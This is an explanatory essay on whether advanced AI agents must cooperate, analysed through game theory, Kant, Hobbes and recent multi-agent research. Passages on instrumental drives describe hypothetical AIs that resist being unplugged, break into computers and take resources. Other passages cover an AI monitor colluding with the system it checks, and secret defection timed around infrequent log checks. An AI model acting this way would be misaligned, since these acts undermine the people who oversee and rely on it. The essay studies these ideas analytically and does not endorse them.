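# Is Cooperation Among Advanced AI Agents Necessary, or Only Desirable?

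## The question and the games used to state it

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal by choosing actions over many steps, usually with little supervision. As these agents come to share computers, markets and networks, AI safety researchers and philosophers have asked whether they would have to cooperate with one another. Some hold that they would, whatever they value, because agents that do not cooperate will fail at their own aims or wreck something they all depend on. Others reply that cooperation would be desirable but that nothing guarantees it. Much of the disagreement arises because people use the same word for different claims.

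Two hypothetical agents share a cluster of machines. One screens candidate medicines for a drug company, and the other tests trading rules for a hedge fund. Their owners have split the computing budget evenly, but nothing stops either agent from taking more than its share. If both keep to their shares, each finishes two jobs a day. If only one takes more, it finishes three jobs and the other finishes none. If both take more, the machines spend much of the day swapping half-finished work in and out of memory, and each agent finishes one job.

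In this case, cooperating means keeping to one's share. More generally, it means acting so that all the parties do better than if each pursued only its own immediate gain. Defecting means overdrawing or, more generally, taking the action that brings a larger immediate gain and leaves the other party worse off.

People who say that the two agents must cooperate could mean any of these:

- **The agent claim:** an agent that overdraws does worse by its own goals. The drug company's agent would end up screening fewer drugs.
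- **The system claim:** a cluster whose agents all overdraw breaks down or stops working.
- **The moral claim:** the agents ought to keep to their shares whether or not it pays them.

None of these claims implies another. If the drug agent overdraws, prospers for years and helps to ruin the cluster for everybody, the system claim is true and the agent claim is false. If the owners disconnect any agent that overdraws, on a cluster with plenty of spare capacity, the agent claim is true even though the cluster was never in danger. Someone who thinks that taking another's share is wrong will still think so if both of the other claims are false.

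### Reasons that hold whatever the goal

An instrumental reason is a reason to do something for the sake of a goal one already has. A traveller who wants to be in Lisbon has an instrumental reason to buy a ticket, even without caring about tickets. The agent claim concerns such reasons, so it does not require the agents to be kind. This is an advantage if the orthogonality thesis in Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) is right. The thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that the agent values for its own sake. One of Bostrom's examples is an AI whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. An argument for cooperation that starts from the good nature of intelligent beings would not apply to that AI. A value-independent argument could, because it holds for agents with any goals,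 whether selfish, altruistic or strange.

Game theory looks suited to the job because the payoffs in its tables represent only how an agent ranks the possible outcomes. Tarsney (2025) sets out the standard version in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* A utility function *u*: *O* → ℝ gives a number to each outcome in a finite set *O*, and the agent follows whichever strategy has the highest probability-weighted average of *u*. Any ranking of outcomes fits this scheme. A payoff of 3 can stand for three drugs screened, three trading rules tested or three villages vaccinated, and two charities competing for the same machines can have the same payoffs as two thieves.

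The scheme assumes that agents maximise expected utility. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, defended this assumption with the example of an agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis. Such an agent will drive in circles and waste its resources, and others can exploit it. He expected self-improving systems to remove such flaws from themselves. Tarsney uses the assumption but is sceptical of arguments of this type, and Bostrom notes that an agent loses little by having some incoherent beliefs if it does not expect to meet clever bookmakers. The dispute hardly matters for the central result about the cluster, which needs only a ranking of four outcomes.

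### The Prisoner's Dilemma

The cluster case has the form of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game that Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised at the RAND Corporation in 1950. Albert Tucker soon added the story of two prisoners, each of whom can go free by betraying the other. In each cell below, the drug agent's payoff comes first.

| | Fund agent keeps to its share | Fund agent overdraws |
|---|---|---|
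| **Drug agent keeps to its share** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Drug agent overdraws** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose that the agents choose once, at the same time, cannot make binding commitments, and will not deal with each other again. If the fund agent keeps to its share, the drug agent finishes three jobs by overdrawing and two by keeping to its own share. If the fund agent overdraws, the drug agent finishes one job by overdrawing and none by keeping to its share. Overdrawing is better in both cases, so game theorists call it dominant. Predicting the fund agent's choice more accurately would not change this. If *p* is the probability that the fund agent keeps to its share, the drug agent expects to finish 2*p* jobs by keeping to its share and 3*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + 2*p* by overdrawing, which is one more job for every value of *p*. The fund agent faces the same payoffs, so both overdraw and each finishes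 one job, when each would have finished two if both had kept to their shares.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each agent, in which no agent can gain by changing only its own strategy. Both agents overdrawing is an equilibrium, since either one would drop from 1 to 0 by holding back. It is the only equilibrium in the table, because in every other cell at least one agent is keeping to its share and would gain by overdrawing. A Pareto improvement is a change that leaves at least one party better off and nobody worse off. Moving from 1, 1 to 2, 2 is a Pareto improvement, but moving from 3, 0 to 2, 2 is not, because the drug agent loses a job. The only equilibrium is therefore also the only outcome in the table from which both agents could gain by moving to another.

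Any four payoffs in the same order give the same result. The game is a social dilemma because each party gains by defecting, but all of them lose if all defect.

For a single round, then, the agent claim is false, because an agent does worse by its own goals if it cooperates, whatever the other does. The system claim has slightly more support, since total output falls from four jobs a day to two when both agents overdraw. But a cluster that finishes two jobs a day still works, even if it performs poorly. Concluding from the table that the cluster would break down requires a further premise about how the machines behave under load.

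The reasoning inside the table holds for every agent that ranks the outcomes as the table does, but not for all agents, so it is not value-independent. Suppose that each agent cared about the total number of jobs finished, no matter whose. Its payoffs would then be 4 when both keep to their shares, 3 when exactly one overdraws and 2 when both do. Keeping to the share would be dominant, and the dilemma would disappear even though the machines are the same.

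### The stag hunt

In a variant of this case, each agent needs some of the other's results to finish its third job. An agent that overdraws leaves its partner unable to produce those results, and so cuts off its own supply. The payoffs are the same four numbers as before, with the top two exchanged.

| | Fund agent keeps to its share | Fund agent overdraws |
|---|---|---|
| **Drug agent keeps to its share** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
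| **Drug agent overdraws** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

This game is called a stag hunt, after a passage in Rousseau where hunters can catch a deer only together, but any one of them can leave his post and catch a hare alone. Neither action is dominant, because an agent does best to keep to its share if the other does (3 against 2) and to overdraw if the other overdraws (1 against 0). The game has two pure-strategy Nash equilibria, one where both agents keep to their shares (3, 3) and one where both overdraw (1, 1), and both agents prefer the first.

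The agents can still fail to reach the outcome in which both keep to their shares. If *p* is the probability that its partner keeps to its share, the drug agent gets 3*p* on average by doing the same and 2*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + *p* by overdrawing, so keeping to its share is better only when *p* is above one half. The threshold is higher when holding back alone leads to a larger loss. If an agent that held back alone also lost two finished jobs, for a payoff of −2, it would need to be more than 75% sure that its partner would hold back too. Even if neither agent is greedy, both may overdraw because each doubts the other, or doubts that the other trusts it.

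In the stag hunt, credible information that the other agent will cooperate is enough to make cooperation the better choice. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that information is not enough by itself, because an agent that knew its partner would cooperate would still gain by overdrawing. The payoffs also have to change. A penalty of more than one job for overdrawing would be sufficient, because 3 minus the penalty is then less than 2 when the partner cooperates, and 1 minus the penalty is less than 0 when the partner overdraws.

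### Devils and drives

The thought that the right penalties could make cooperators of thoroughly selfish beings is much older than game theory. Kant, in *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), asked what could guarantee peace among people who do not aim at it, and remarked that even a nation of devils could form a state, provided that the devils had understanding. Each devil wants laws for its own preservation and secretly wants to exempt itself from them. The task is to design a constitution under which the devils' private intentions check one another, so that they behave in public as if they had no such intentions. (Hobbes had already given the opposite view to his "Foole", who sees no reason to keep an agreement when breaking it pays.)

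Kant's devils are a better model for AI agents than most, since nothing in his remark depends on what the devils want. But the remark doesn't fully support the claim about agents, because the devils cooperate under a constitution that somebody has to set up and enforce. Kant thought that people who can affect one another must all live under some civil constitution, and that one may compel a lawless neighbour either to join or to move away. He was less hopeful about states. He thought they refuse to submit to a common law, and that the alliance they might accept instead would be in constant danger of collapse. Kant also calls peace a direct duty in the same essay, which is the moral claim, but he did not derive that duty from the devils' self-interest.

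The AI version of the question grew out of work on what very capable machines would do by default. It also helps with the problem about values, because it is unclear why agents with unrelated goals would ever face a Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose we know nothing about the drug agent's goal, and it is equally likely to rank the four cells in any order. Overdrawing would be dominant in 6 of the 24 possible orders and keeping to the share in another 6. In the other 12, the better action would depend on what the fund agent did. (Tarsney models ignorance of an agent's goals in a similar way, with a randomly drawn utility function that favours no outcome in advance.) On those odds, there is no general tendency to overdraw or to hold back, but computing time is useful for almost any goal, which shifts the odds towards overdrawing.

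Bostrom calls something a convergent instrumental value if attaining it would raise an agent's chances of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". He lists self-preservation, keeping one's final goals intact, cognitive enhancement, better technology and the acquisition of resources. Omohundro (2007), in *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*, had proposed four "drives" (efficiency, self-preservation, resource acquisition and creativity) and developed them in a 2008 paper, "The Basic AI Drives". Omohundro's standard example is a robot whose only goal is to win chess games. It resists being unplugged because it could then win no more games, and it breaks into other computers because more computation would improve its play.

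Researchers disagree about how much such lists predict. Benson-Tilsen and Soares offered a mathematical model in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, but Tarsney points out that it rests on substantial assumptions about the environment, such as discrete regions among which the agent divides its resources. Using a more general approach, he finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but also that one often cannot rank an agent's options by power without knowing its goals.

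Cooperation is on neither list. If anything, the lists make the dilemma more likely, because agents with nothing else in common would still have a reason to want the same machines. Omohundro does mention trade, writing in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) that a system that finds resources held by others will be motivated to take them by "trade, manipulation, theft, domination, or murder". Trade is one of five methods, and nothing in the drive favours it. He proposes building the systems with cooperative goals and surrounding them with law and enforcement, as human societies do with sociopaths, which suggests that he does not expect the drives alone to lead to cooperation.

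Omohundro had come closer to the agent claim a few years before. Slides from one of his talks, Omohundro (2009), include the question "Is built-in cooperation necessary?" and then sketch a "rational peace" in which agents reveal their source code and accept limited surveillance. The abstract of another talk from that year, Omohundro (2009), *Creating a Cooperative Future*, gives the reasoning. Two entities may cooperate if their goals reinforce each other, if they can avoid harming each other, or if at least one of them cares about the other. Where they conflict, each will make itself so complicated that its rival must waste resources keeping track of it, and this waste gives both a reason to prefer peace. He thought this would let "some range of weaker entities" live alongside stronger ones. This argument from self-interest is promising, but it gives no reason to keep peace with an entity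 too weak to fall within that range.

Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, described the same dependence in terms of payoffs. Whether an AI turns to aggression depends mainly on what it expects from cooperating compared with fighting, and an AI that might well lose has less motive to fight. So cooperation could be useful for a very wide range of goals but not in a wide range of situations, which Bostrom's definition also requires. Bostrom gives the example of an AI that only wants to calculate digits of pi. It may cooperate for as long as that yields the most digits, but it would stop the moment it expected more from destroying humanity. He grants that powerful rivals could change an agent's instrumental reasons in ways that nobody yet fully understands. Later arguments for the agent claim and the system claim take up this possibility, including one from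 2026 that makes cooperation a necessary condition.

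## What "cooperation", "stable" and "necessary" can mean

In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) write that in a world of many humans and many AIs, cooperation is "a necessary condition for sustained beneficial outcomes". By cooperation they mean the negotiation through which a society settles on good equilibria and avoids harmful ones, and they add that this can include competition between individuals. Their claim therefore doesn't imply that the drug company's agent should keep to its share of the cluster, though a reader with that example in mind will probably take it that way. If a scramble for machines turned out to be the best way to run clusters, a society could cooperate in this sense while the two agents overdrew every day.

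So a person can accept the sentence and still have no view about the drug agent. Accepting it commits them to different claims depending on what "cooperation" means, what kind of stability "sustained" implies, and what "necessary" leaves unspecified.

### Five senses of cooperation

The narrowest common sense of "cooperation" is *costly help*. *Networks of reliable reputations and cooperation* defines cooperation as a costly act that benefits another individual, where the benefit *b* is greater than the cost *c*, and *c* is greater than zero. The Prisoner's Dilemma on the cluster fits this definition. Whatever the other agent does, an agent that keeps to its share loses one job and gives the other agent two, so *c* = 1 and *b* = 2. If both keep to their shares, each gets *b* − *c* = 1 more job than if both overdraw. In the stag hunt, though, an agent whose partner holds back does best to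 hold back too, so its restraint has no cost and isn't costly help.

Biologists add a condition about causes. *Microbial Primer* (West and Griffin, 2024) defines a trait as cooperative if it benefits another individual and natural selection favours it at least partly because of that benefit. Elephant dung feeds beetles, but elephants don't produce it for that reason, so they aren't cooperating with the beetles. Similarly, an agent that frees up machines because it has run out of work helps its neighbour only by accident. Cooperation in this sense doesn't require kindness. *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment* reserves "altruism" for a willingness to give up payoffs for someone else, and uses "cooperation" for behaviour that benefits others.

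*Coordination* means settling on one of several outcomes, any of which would work if everyone chose it. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *Teaming Up with AI*, use driving to distinguish it from cooperation. Drivers coordinate by settling on the left or the right side of the road, and they cooperate by staying on that side even when they could gain by crossing over to overtake. Other researchers use "cooperation" for both, which is one reason traffic examples seem to support so many different conclusions.

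Philosophers of action are more interested in *joint work*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* describes John Searle's example of people scattered around a park who all run to the same shelter when it starts to rain. A dance troupe could make the same movements as part of a performance, but only the dancers would be doing something together. Searle attributed the difference to the dancers' intentions. Michael Bratman added that the plans of people who act together have to mesh, so two people do not share an intention to paint a house if one plans to paint it all green and the other all purple.

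Salomone-Sehr's account in *Cooperation* requires less agreement than this. In his account, people cooperate when their activities interlock to serve a common purpose and nobody undermines anyone else's agency, for instance by coercion or exploitation. A worker on an assembly line can cooperate without caring about the firm's profits or even knowing what the product is for. Prisoners of war whose captors force them to build a bridge do not cooperate, even if they come to share the intention to build it. The account also excludes some arrangements that benefit everyone, such as exploitative jobs that leave workers better off than they would be unemployed.

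Rivals can cooperate by *keeping to rules while competing*. Two firms bidding for the same contract do this if neither bribes the buyer. As in costly help, each gives up an advantage, but neither wants the other to succeed. Rivals can even work together. Salomone-Sehr imagines a singing contest in which the contestants have to perform duets but the judges score each singer separately.

Finally, cooperation can mean a whole society's *choice of good equilibria*. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), which gave a research field its name, describes problems of cooperation as those in which agents look for ways to improve their joint welfare. Trivedi and colleagues apply this idea to a whole society and how it chooses equilibria. They say the society need never reach an equilibrium, because the equilibrium keeps moving.

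The cluster's working definition of cooperation (acting so that all the parties do better than if each pursued only its immediate gain) lies between these extremes. It doesn't require sacrifice or a shared project, but it concerns what particular agents do, and we can check whether they did it.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) classifies the ways groups of AI agents can go wrong by how far the agents' goals agree and whether anyone wants the agents to cooperate.

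*Miscoordination* is a failure to cooperate among agents that have the same goal. In one demonstration, a GPT-3.5 model was trained on the American habit of pulling right for an emergency vehicle, and another on the Indian habit of pulling left. When these two models drove together, the emergency vehicle did not get a clear path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. Both had the goal of letting the vehicle through, but they had learned incompatible ways of doing it and had no chance to agree on one.

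*Conflict* is a failure to cooperate among agents whose goals differ but are not completely opposed. It includes any outcome that allows a Pareto improvement, so it covers overfishing as well as war. On the cluster, mutual overdrawing counts as conflict. It is slightly odd that the definition excludes the case where the drug agent takes the machines and leaves the fund agent with nothing, but any change that helped the fund agent would make the drug agent worse off.

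*Collusion* is cooperation that people don't want. For example, sellers who should compete may keep prices high together, and an AI system that should check another system's work may cover for it instead. The scheme has no entry for failed cooperation when goals are completely opposed, because one side can then gain only what the other loses.

The distinction matters especially for advanced agents. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less of a problem as agents get better at communicating and at predicting one another. They do not expect the same of conflict and collusion, which arise from what agents want and could get worse as agents become more capable.

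### Four senses of stability

Game theorists often use "stable" to mean only that an outcome is a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent gains by changing its own strategy alone. Mutual overdrawing in the Prisoner's Dilemma is stable in this sense. The philosopher David Lewis's coordination equilibrium is stricter. As Salomone-Sehr explains it, an agent that deviates alone makes things worse for itself and for others. Everyone driving on the right meets this standard, but mutual overdrawing doesn't, because an agent that stops overdrawing loses one job while its rival gains two.

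Biologists usually ask whether a few individuals with a different strategy could spread through a population. Some bacteria release siderophores, molecules that gather iron for any cell nearby. A colony of producers grows better than a colony of non-producers, but in a well-mixed population the non-producers outcompete the producers because they take up the iron without using their own resources to collect it. West and Griffin describe this happening in the lungs of people with cystic fibrosis, where non-producers gradually displaced producers. The bacteria survived this collapse of cooperation and switched to a less efficient method of getting iron that their neighbours could not exploit.

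A third kind of stability is that of a shared resource rather than anyone's strategy. *Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (Chacon-Chamorro, Pinzón and colleagues, 2025) uses a game in which people or GPT-4 agents pick apples from six trees. Apples grow back at a rate that depends on how many are left, and a tree disappears for good once someone takes its last apple. The orchard lasts if enough players leave enough apples, even if each of them could gain by taking more and a few others do take more.

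Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues mainly studied recovery after a shock. They put a bot that harvested without restraint into every game, and removed apples at random between one and three times. They scored each group on four indicators: apples remaining, trees remaining, how evenly the players had eaten and how long they waited between apples. Each score compares the indicator's course through the decline and recovery with a baseline that had no disruption, and a score of 1 means that the group kept up with the baseline. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the four, so one low score lowers it sharply. A group with scores of 1, 1, 1 and 0.25 would get about 0.57, whereas the ordinary average would be 0.81.

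The choice of baseline makes a large difference. An earlier version of the method compared each system with its own undisturbed behaviour. That suits a study of one system, but it would give a perfect score to a cluster whose agents always overdraw, as long as the cluster returned to its low output of two jobs a day after every power cut. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues used a common baseline to compare different groups. *Cooperative Resilience in Artificial Intelligence Multiagent Systems* (2024), which introduced the method, had tied resilience to events that threaten joint welfare. A system can sometimes do better by changing than by returning to its earlier state, and the paper's definition covered the ability to transform as well as to recover.

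(Mathematicians have a further notion, which Trivedi and colleagues use in an appendix. An equilibrium is stochastically stable if a population whose members make occasional mistakes still spends part of its time there as the mistakes become vanishingly rare. For some ways of adapting, the time needed to get there grows exponentially with the size of the population, so a bad arrangement can last a long while without being stable in this sense.)

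None of these properties makes an arrangement good. An arrangement can also have some of them without the others, as familiar cases show.

### Five cases

In a chess match, whatever helps White on the board hurts Black, so the players have nothing to gain jointly there. *Intentional cooperation and acting as part of a single body* (Blomberg 2021) treats chess as something two people intentionally do together, but not as intentional cooperation. Responding to each other's moves is not enough to make it so. Salomone-Sehr makes the same point about two boxers in a clinch, who constantly adjust to each other, each to frustrate the other. Yet chess players do keep to the rules, and a player who could shift a bishop unnoticed but doesn't is giving up an advantage. Both players also want the match to take place. Whether they are cooperating therefore depends on whether we mean the moves or the match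 as an event.

Firms in a price cartel agree to keep prices high. Each gives up the customers it could win by undercutting the others, which is costly help. The firms also coordinate on one of many possible prices, and they may work together closely to maintain it. But their customers pay more, so the cartel is hardly a good equilibrium for society, and Hammond and colleagues would call it collusion. By the working definition, the firms cooperate with one another but not with their customers. A cartel is also unstable if the firms interact only once, because each would gain by cutting its price.

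**Mutual deterrence.** Two armed states leave each other alone because each expects the other to retaliate. Both do better than they would in a war. If retaliation is certain, an attack would leave the attacker worse off, so neither state sacrifices anything by holding back. They don't need a common project or rule. The arrangement is a Nash equilibrium as long as both can retaliate, but it may be very bad at recovering from shocks, since a single false alarm could start a war and the threats themselves would not restore peace. Optimists and pessimists about deterrence can both appeal to "stability" because they mean different things by it.

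**Drivers keeping to one side of the road** are close to a case of pure coordination. Once the others have chosen a side, wanting to get home alive is reason enough for a driver to choose the same one. Keeping to that side means giving something up for the others only when a driver would gain by crossing over. Salomone-Sehr would probably still count the drivers as cooperating, as long as nobody undermines anyone else's agency, as he does with commuters who walk through a crowded station without colliding.

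**Predators and their prey.** Foxes depend on hares, and the two can live in the same valley for centuries and recover together after a hard winter. But natural selection doesn't favour hares for feeding foxes, and the animals have no common purpose or rules. Calling this cooperation because the valley as a whole keeps going would make nearly anything that lasts cooperation, so it is more accurate to say that a system can persist without cooperation.

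### What "necessary" leaves open

Cooperation is necessary for a result, under given conditions, if the result never occurs without it under those conditions. It is sufficient if it always brings the result about, and merely useful if it makes the result more likely or better. A single counterexample refutes a claim that cooperation is necessary or sufficient, but not a claim that it is useful. Foxes and hares show that cooperation isn't necessary for a system to persist, and the cartel shows that it isn't sufficient for a good outcome.

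*CooperBench* (January 2026) found that coding agents working together performed much worse than a single agent given the same total workload, and named this the "curse of coordination". Newer agents may do better, but cooperation was plainly not necessary for finishing those programming tasks, and it seems to have hindered the work.

Whether cooperation is necessary also depends on the goal. Bacteria in an infected lung needed to cooperate to collect iron more efficiently, but not to survive. Similarly, the cluster can reach its full output only if both agents show restraint, but it can keep running without it.

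Whether cooperation is necessary also depends on whose goal it serves. In *The Energy Society* (2026), a simulation in which AI agents must maintain their energy or shut down, agents rarely donated energy when competing. They donated much more often when they shared an objective, mainly to revive larger models. Some agents that had been efficient as competitors became inefficient or shut down because they gave so much away. Even if the group had needed these donations, it would not follow that an agent had to make them to survive.

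Whether cooperation is necessary usually depends most on the conditions. Trivedi and colleagues consider the objection that competition will produce cooperation by itself, because users and regulators will reject uncooperative systems. They reply that selection favours cooperation when agents meet repeatedly, can identify their partners and have ways to build reputations and punish defectors, and when it acts before too much damage has accumulated. They think AI deployment often fails to meet these conditions. Their reply is plausible, but it implies that agents will often have no selfish reason to cooperate, which counts against the agent claim.

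Researchers can, without misleading anyone, test cooperation in settings chosen to make it necessary for success. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) measures cooperation by an agent's success with many different partners, in settings where the agent does well if, and only if, it takes up opportunities for mutual gain. This is a sensible way to measure a skill, but because the researchers chose the settings for this property, a high score doesn't show how common such settings are elsewhere.

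### How a definition can settle the dispute

If cooperation means whatever process leads a society to good equilibria and away from harmful ones, then hardly any observation could count against the claim that cooperation is necessary. A society of humans and AIs that had good outcomes for a hundred years would count as having cooperated, whether its members shared their machines, fought over them or traded them at auction.

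This is a little unfair to Trivedi and colleagues, whose definition includes negotiation and so excludes good outcomes that come about by luck or that a single powerful agent imposes on everyone. They also argue separately that such an agent could not predict how everyone would respond to it, and that imposing outcomes would lack the legitimacy on which coordination depends. If those arguments work, they establish something important, but the conclusion then rests on them rather than on the definition. The paper also confuses matters by describing cooperation both as a process for selecting equilibria and as a property of equilibria. A process can run properly and still end badly, so if cooperation is a process, its value is an empirical question. If only successful selection counts as cooperation, the claim that it is necessary is close to a truism.

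The narrow senses, by contrast, make the necessity claim too easy to refute. If cooperation means help that requires a sacrifice, the drivers are a counterexample, since they get a good and lasting outcome while giving up almost nothing. If it means joint work, two agents with enforced quotas are a counterexample, because they can use the same machines for years without working on anything together.

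It is a mistake to defend the claim in the broad sense and then apply it in a narrow one. Even if every flourishing society has some way of reaching good equilibria, we can't infer from that whether the drug agent should take a third job today. Trivedi and colleagues do not make this inference (their recommendations concern how people should design and test AI systems), but a reader could easily make it from the words "necessary condition".

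The table lists the main claims from weakest to strongest, where a stronger claim takes less to refute. "Cooperation" has its working definition in every row except the top one. The order is rough because the system claim and the agent claim do not imply each other, and the moral claim is last only because it is a different kind of claim.

| Claim | What would refute it |
|---|---|
| A society that keeps reaching good outcomes has negotiated its way to them, perhaps through competition. | Good outcomes that lasted through luck, or because one party imposed them |
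| Cooperation serves some agents' goals in some situations. | Proof that it never does, which the stag hunt already rules out |
| Cooperation serves most goals in most situations. | A common type of situation in which defecting serves most goals better |
| A system whose agents do not cooperate breaks down or stops working (the system claim). | One shared system that keeps working although its agents do not cooperate |
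| Under stated conditions, such as repeated dealings between identifiable agents, an agent that does not cooperate does worse by its own goals (the agent claim, with conditions). | One agent that meets the conditions, defects and does better |
| An agent that does not cooperate does worse by its own goals, whatever they are and whatever the situation (the agent claim, without conditions). | One profitable defection anywhere, such as in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma |
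| Agents ought to cooperate whether or not it pays them (the moral claim). | An argument that they have no such duty, which payoffs alone cannot supply |

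## Does defection pay when agents meet again?

The drug company's agent and the hedge fund's agent share their cluster for more than one day. If the drug agent overdraws on Monday, the fund agent can overdraw on Tuesday and every day after. The argument that overdrawing is always in an agent's interest rests on the assumption that the two will never deal with each other again. It doesn't cover this case, so the agent claim could still be true of agents that expect to meet again.

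### Hobbes's Foole

Hobbes took up the question in chapter 15 of *Leviathan* (1651), where the Foole says that "there is no such thing as justice". The Foole admits that people make covenants and that others call it unjust to break them, but asks whether breaking one might sometimes be reasonable, since it is reasonable for people to look after their own good. He is thinking mostly of very large prizes, because someone who wins a kingdom by treachery no longer has to fear what other people say or could do about it.

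Hobbes thinks a promise binds nobody while neither side has any security that the other will perform. He and the Foole disagree about cases where the other side has already performed, or where some power could compel performance. Hobbes says that breaking a promise in these cases is unreasonable even if it happens to turn out well, because as far as anyone can foresee it leads to ruin. Nobody survives a war of all against all without allies. Allies who know that a person thinks it reasonable to deceive them will accept that person only by mistake, and it is foolish to stake one's life on other people's mistakes. An attempt to seize the kingdom will probably fail, and a usurper who succeeds teaches others to try the same.

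This is a good argument about open treachery. It is weaker against a Foole who cheats in secret, because Hobbes treats the breach itself as a declaration of the cheat's principles. Someone who knows roughly how likely discovery is doesn't have to trust to luck, and can weigh the risk against the prize. The reply also assumes that exclusion is fatal, which is less obvious for an agent much stronger than its neighbours. (David Gauthier later gave the Foole a different answer, which depends on how well others can see a person's dispositions.)

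### How much future is enough

We can weigh these using the theory of repeated games. Let *T* be the payoff for overdrawing while the other agent holds back, *R* the payoff to each when both hold back, *P* the payoff to each when both overdraw, and *S* the payoff for holding back alone. On the cluster, *T*, *R*, *P* and *S* are 3, 2, 1 and 0. Let δ, the discount factor, be the weight an agent gives to tomorrow's payoff compared with today's. It combines the agent's patience with the chance that the two agents meet again, so a perfectly patient agent with an 80% chance of meeting its partner again has δ = 0.8.

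Suppose that the fund agent holds back until the drug agent overdraws once, and then overdraws forever. If the drug agent always holds back, it receives *R* every day, for a total of

*R* + δ*R* + δ²*R* + … = *R*/(1 − δ).

If it overdraws today, it receives *T* once. After that the best it can do is to overdraw as well and receive *P* every day, for a total of *T* + δ*P*/(1 − δ). Holding back is at least as good when

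*R*/(1 − δ) ≥ *T* + δ*P*/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives *R* ≥ (1 − δ)*T* + δ*P*, and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*).

For the cluster this is (3 − 2)/(3 − 1) = 1/2. A patient agent therefore gains nothing by defecting if the chance of meeting again is at least even, which seems an easy condition to satisfy. Waiting to defect doesn't help either, because the agent faces the same choice every morning.

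The Foole's kingdom corresponds to a large value of *T*. If overdrawing brought in ten jobs a day instead of three, the threshold would rise to 8/9. A large gain might also be available only once. At δ = 0.8, the drug agent's future with a cooperative partner is worth four jobs more than its future with a hostile one, since one extra job a day from tomorrow onwards adds up to δ/(1 − δ) = 4. Any single breach that yields more than four extra jobs therefore leaves the agent better off, even if retaliation is certain and permanent. Hobbes could still say that such opportunities are rare, but that is an empirical claim he would have to defend separately for AI agents.

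Secrecy has a similar effect. Suppose the fund agent detects an overdraft with probability *q*. At δ = 0.8, one overdraft gains the drug agent a job and loses it four jobs if detected, so overdrawing pays whenever *q* is below a quarter. In general, holding back requires *q* ≥ (1 − δ)/δ. If the fund agent always detects overdrafts but reads the cluster's logs only every ten days, the drug agent can overdraw for ten days before anyone responds. Holding back then requires δ¹⁰ ≥ 1/2, or δ of at least about 0.93.

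### The folk theorem

Permanent retaliation is one strategy among many, and the general result is known as the folk theorem. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) proved a strong version in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*. Each player has a minimum payoff, which is the lowest the others can hold that player to when the player responds as well as possible. In a two-player game that goes on indefinitely, any feasible pair of average payoffs that gives each player more than this minimum can arise in equilibrium if the players are patient enough. The equilibrium is also "perfect", meaning that carrying out the threatened punishments would be in the players' interest if the occasion arose. With three or more players, the theorem needs an extra condition that makes it possible to reward those who punish.

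James Friedman had proved a simpler version in 1971, in which players respond to a deviation by permanently playing an equilibrium of the single-round game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the two versions cover the same outcomes because the worst the fund agent can do to the drug agent is overdraw. That leaves the drug agent with one job, the same as in the single-round equilibrium.

The folk theorem proves only that cooperation can be an equilibrium, though people sometimes cite it as proof that repetition produces cooperation. It is also an equilibrium for both agents to overdraw in every round, however patient they are (at every value of δ). If the fund agent is going to overdraw tomorrow whatever happens today, the drug agent loses a job by holding back and gains nothing later. Fudenberg and Maskin give a Prisoner's Dilemma whose threshold is also 1/2. Below it, defection in every round is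 the only equilibrium. At 1/2, many others suddenly appear, but constant defection is still an equilibrium.

Many of the new equilibria are lopsided. In one, both agents hold back for two days, then the drug agent overdraws on the third while the fund agent holds back, and the cycle repeats. The drug agent averages 2⅓ jobs a day and the fund agent 1⅓. At δ = 0.9, neither agent gains by departing from the cycle if any departure leads to permanent overdrawing. The fund agent accepts the loss every third day because the alternative is one job a day forever. So even where repetition makes some restraint profitable, it doesn't determine how much each agent holds back.

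The game also must not have a last round that everybody can foresee. On a known last day, both agents overdraw because nobody can retaliate afterwards. Nothing they do the day before can change that, so they overdraw then too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier day. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore decide at random after each round whether their language-model agents will play another.

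Real people do often cooperate in long games with a fixed end, as Fudenberg and Maskin acknowledge. One explanation is that each player thinks the other might be slightly irrational, for example someone who cooperates until betrayed, and so has a reason to keep cooperating. But Fudenberg and Maskin show that different kinds of irrationality, however improbable, can support the whole range of outcomes that an endless game allows. This explains how cooperation could last in a game with a fixed end, but again it doesn't make cooperation the only rational course.

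### Axelrod's tournaments

Since theory allows so many outcomes, one way to learn which strategies do well is to test them. Around 1980, the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited people to submit programs that would play the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against one another, and ranked the programs by average score. Anatol Rapoport's entry, tit-for-tat, cooperates in the first round and then copies whatever its partner did in the previous round. It won the first tournament against 13 other entries, and then a second with 63 strategies, most of them submitted by people who knew it had won the first.

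Axelrod attributed tit-for-tat's success to five properties: it is never the first to defect, it retaliates, it forgives, it doesn't try to outscore its partner, and it is easy to understand. Tit-for-tat can never outscore its partner in a match, because it defects only in reply. It won overall because it and its partners repeatedly scored well together.

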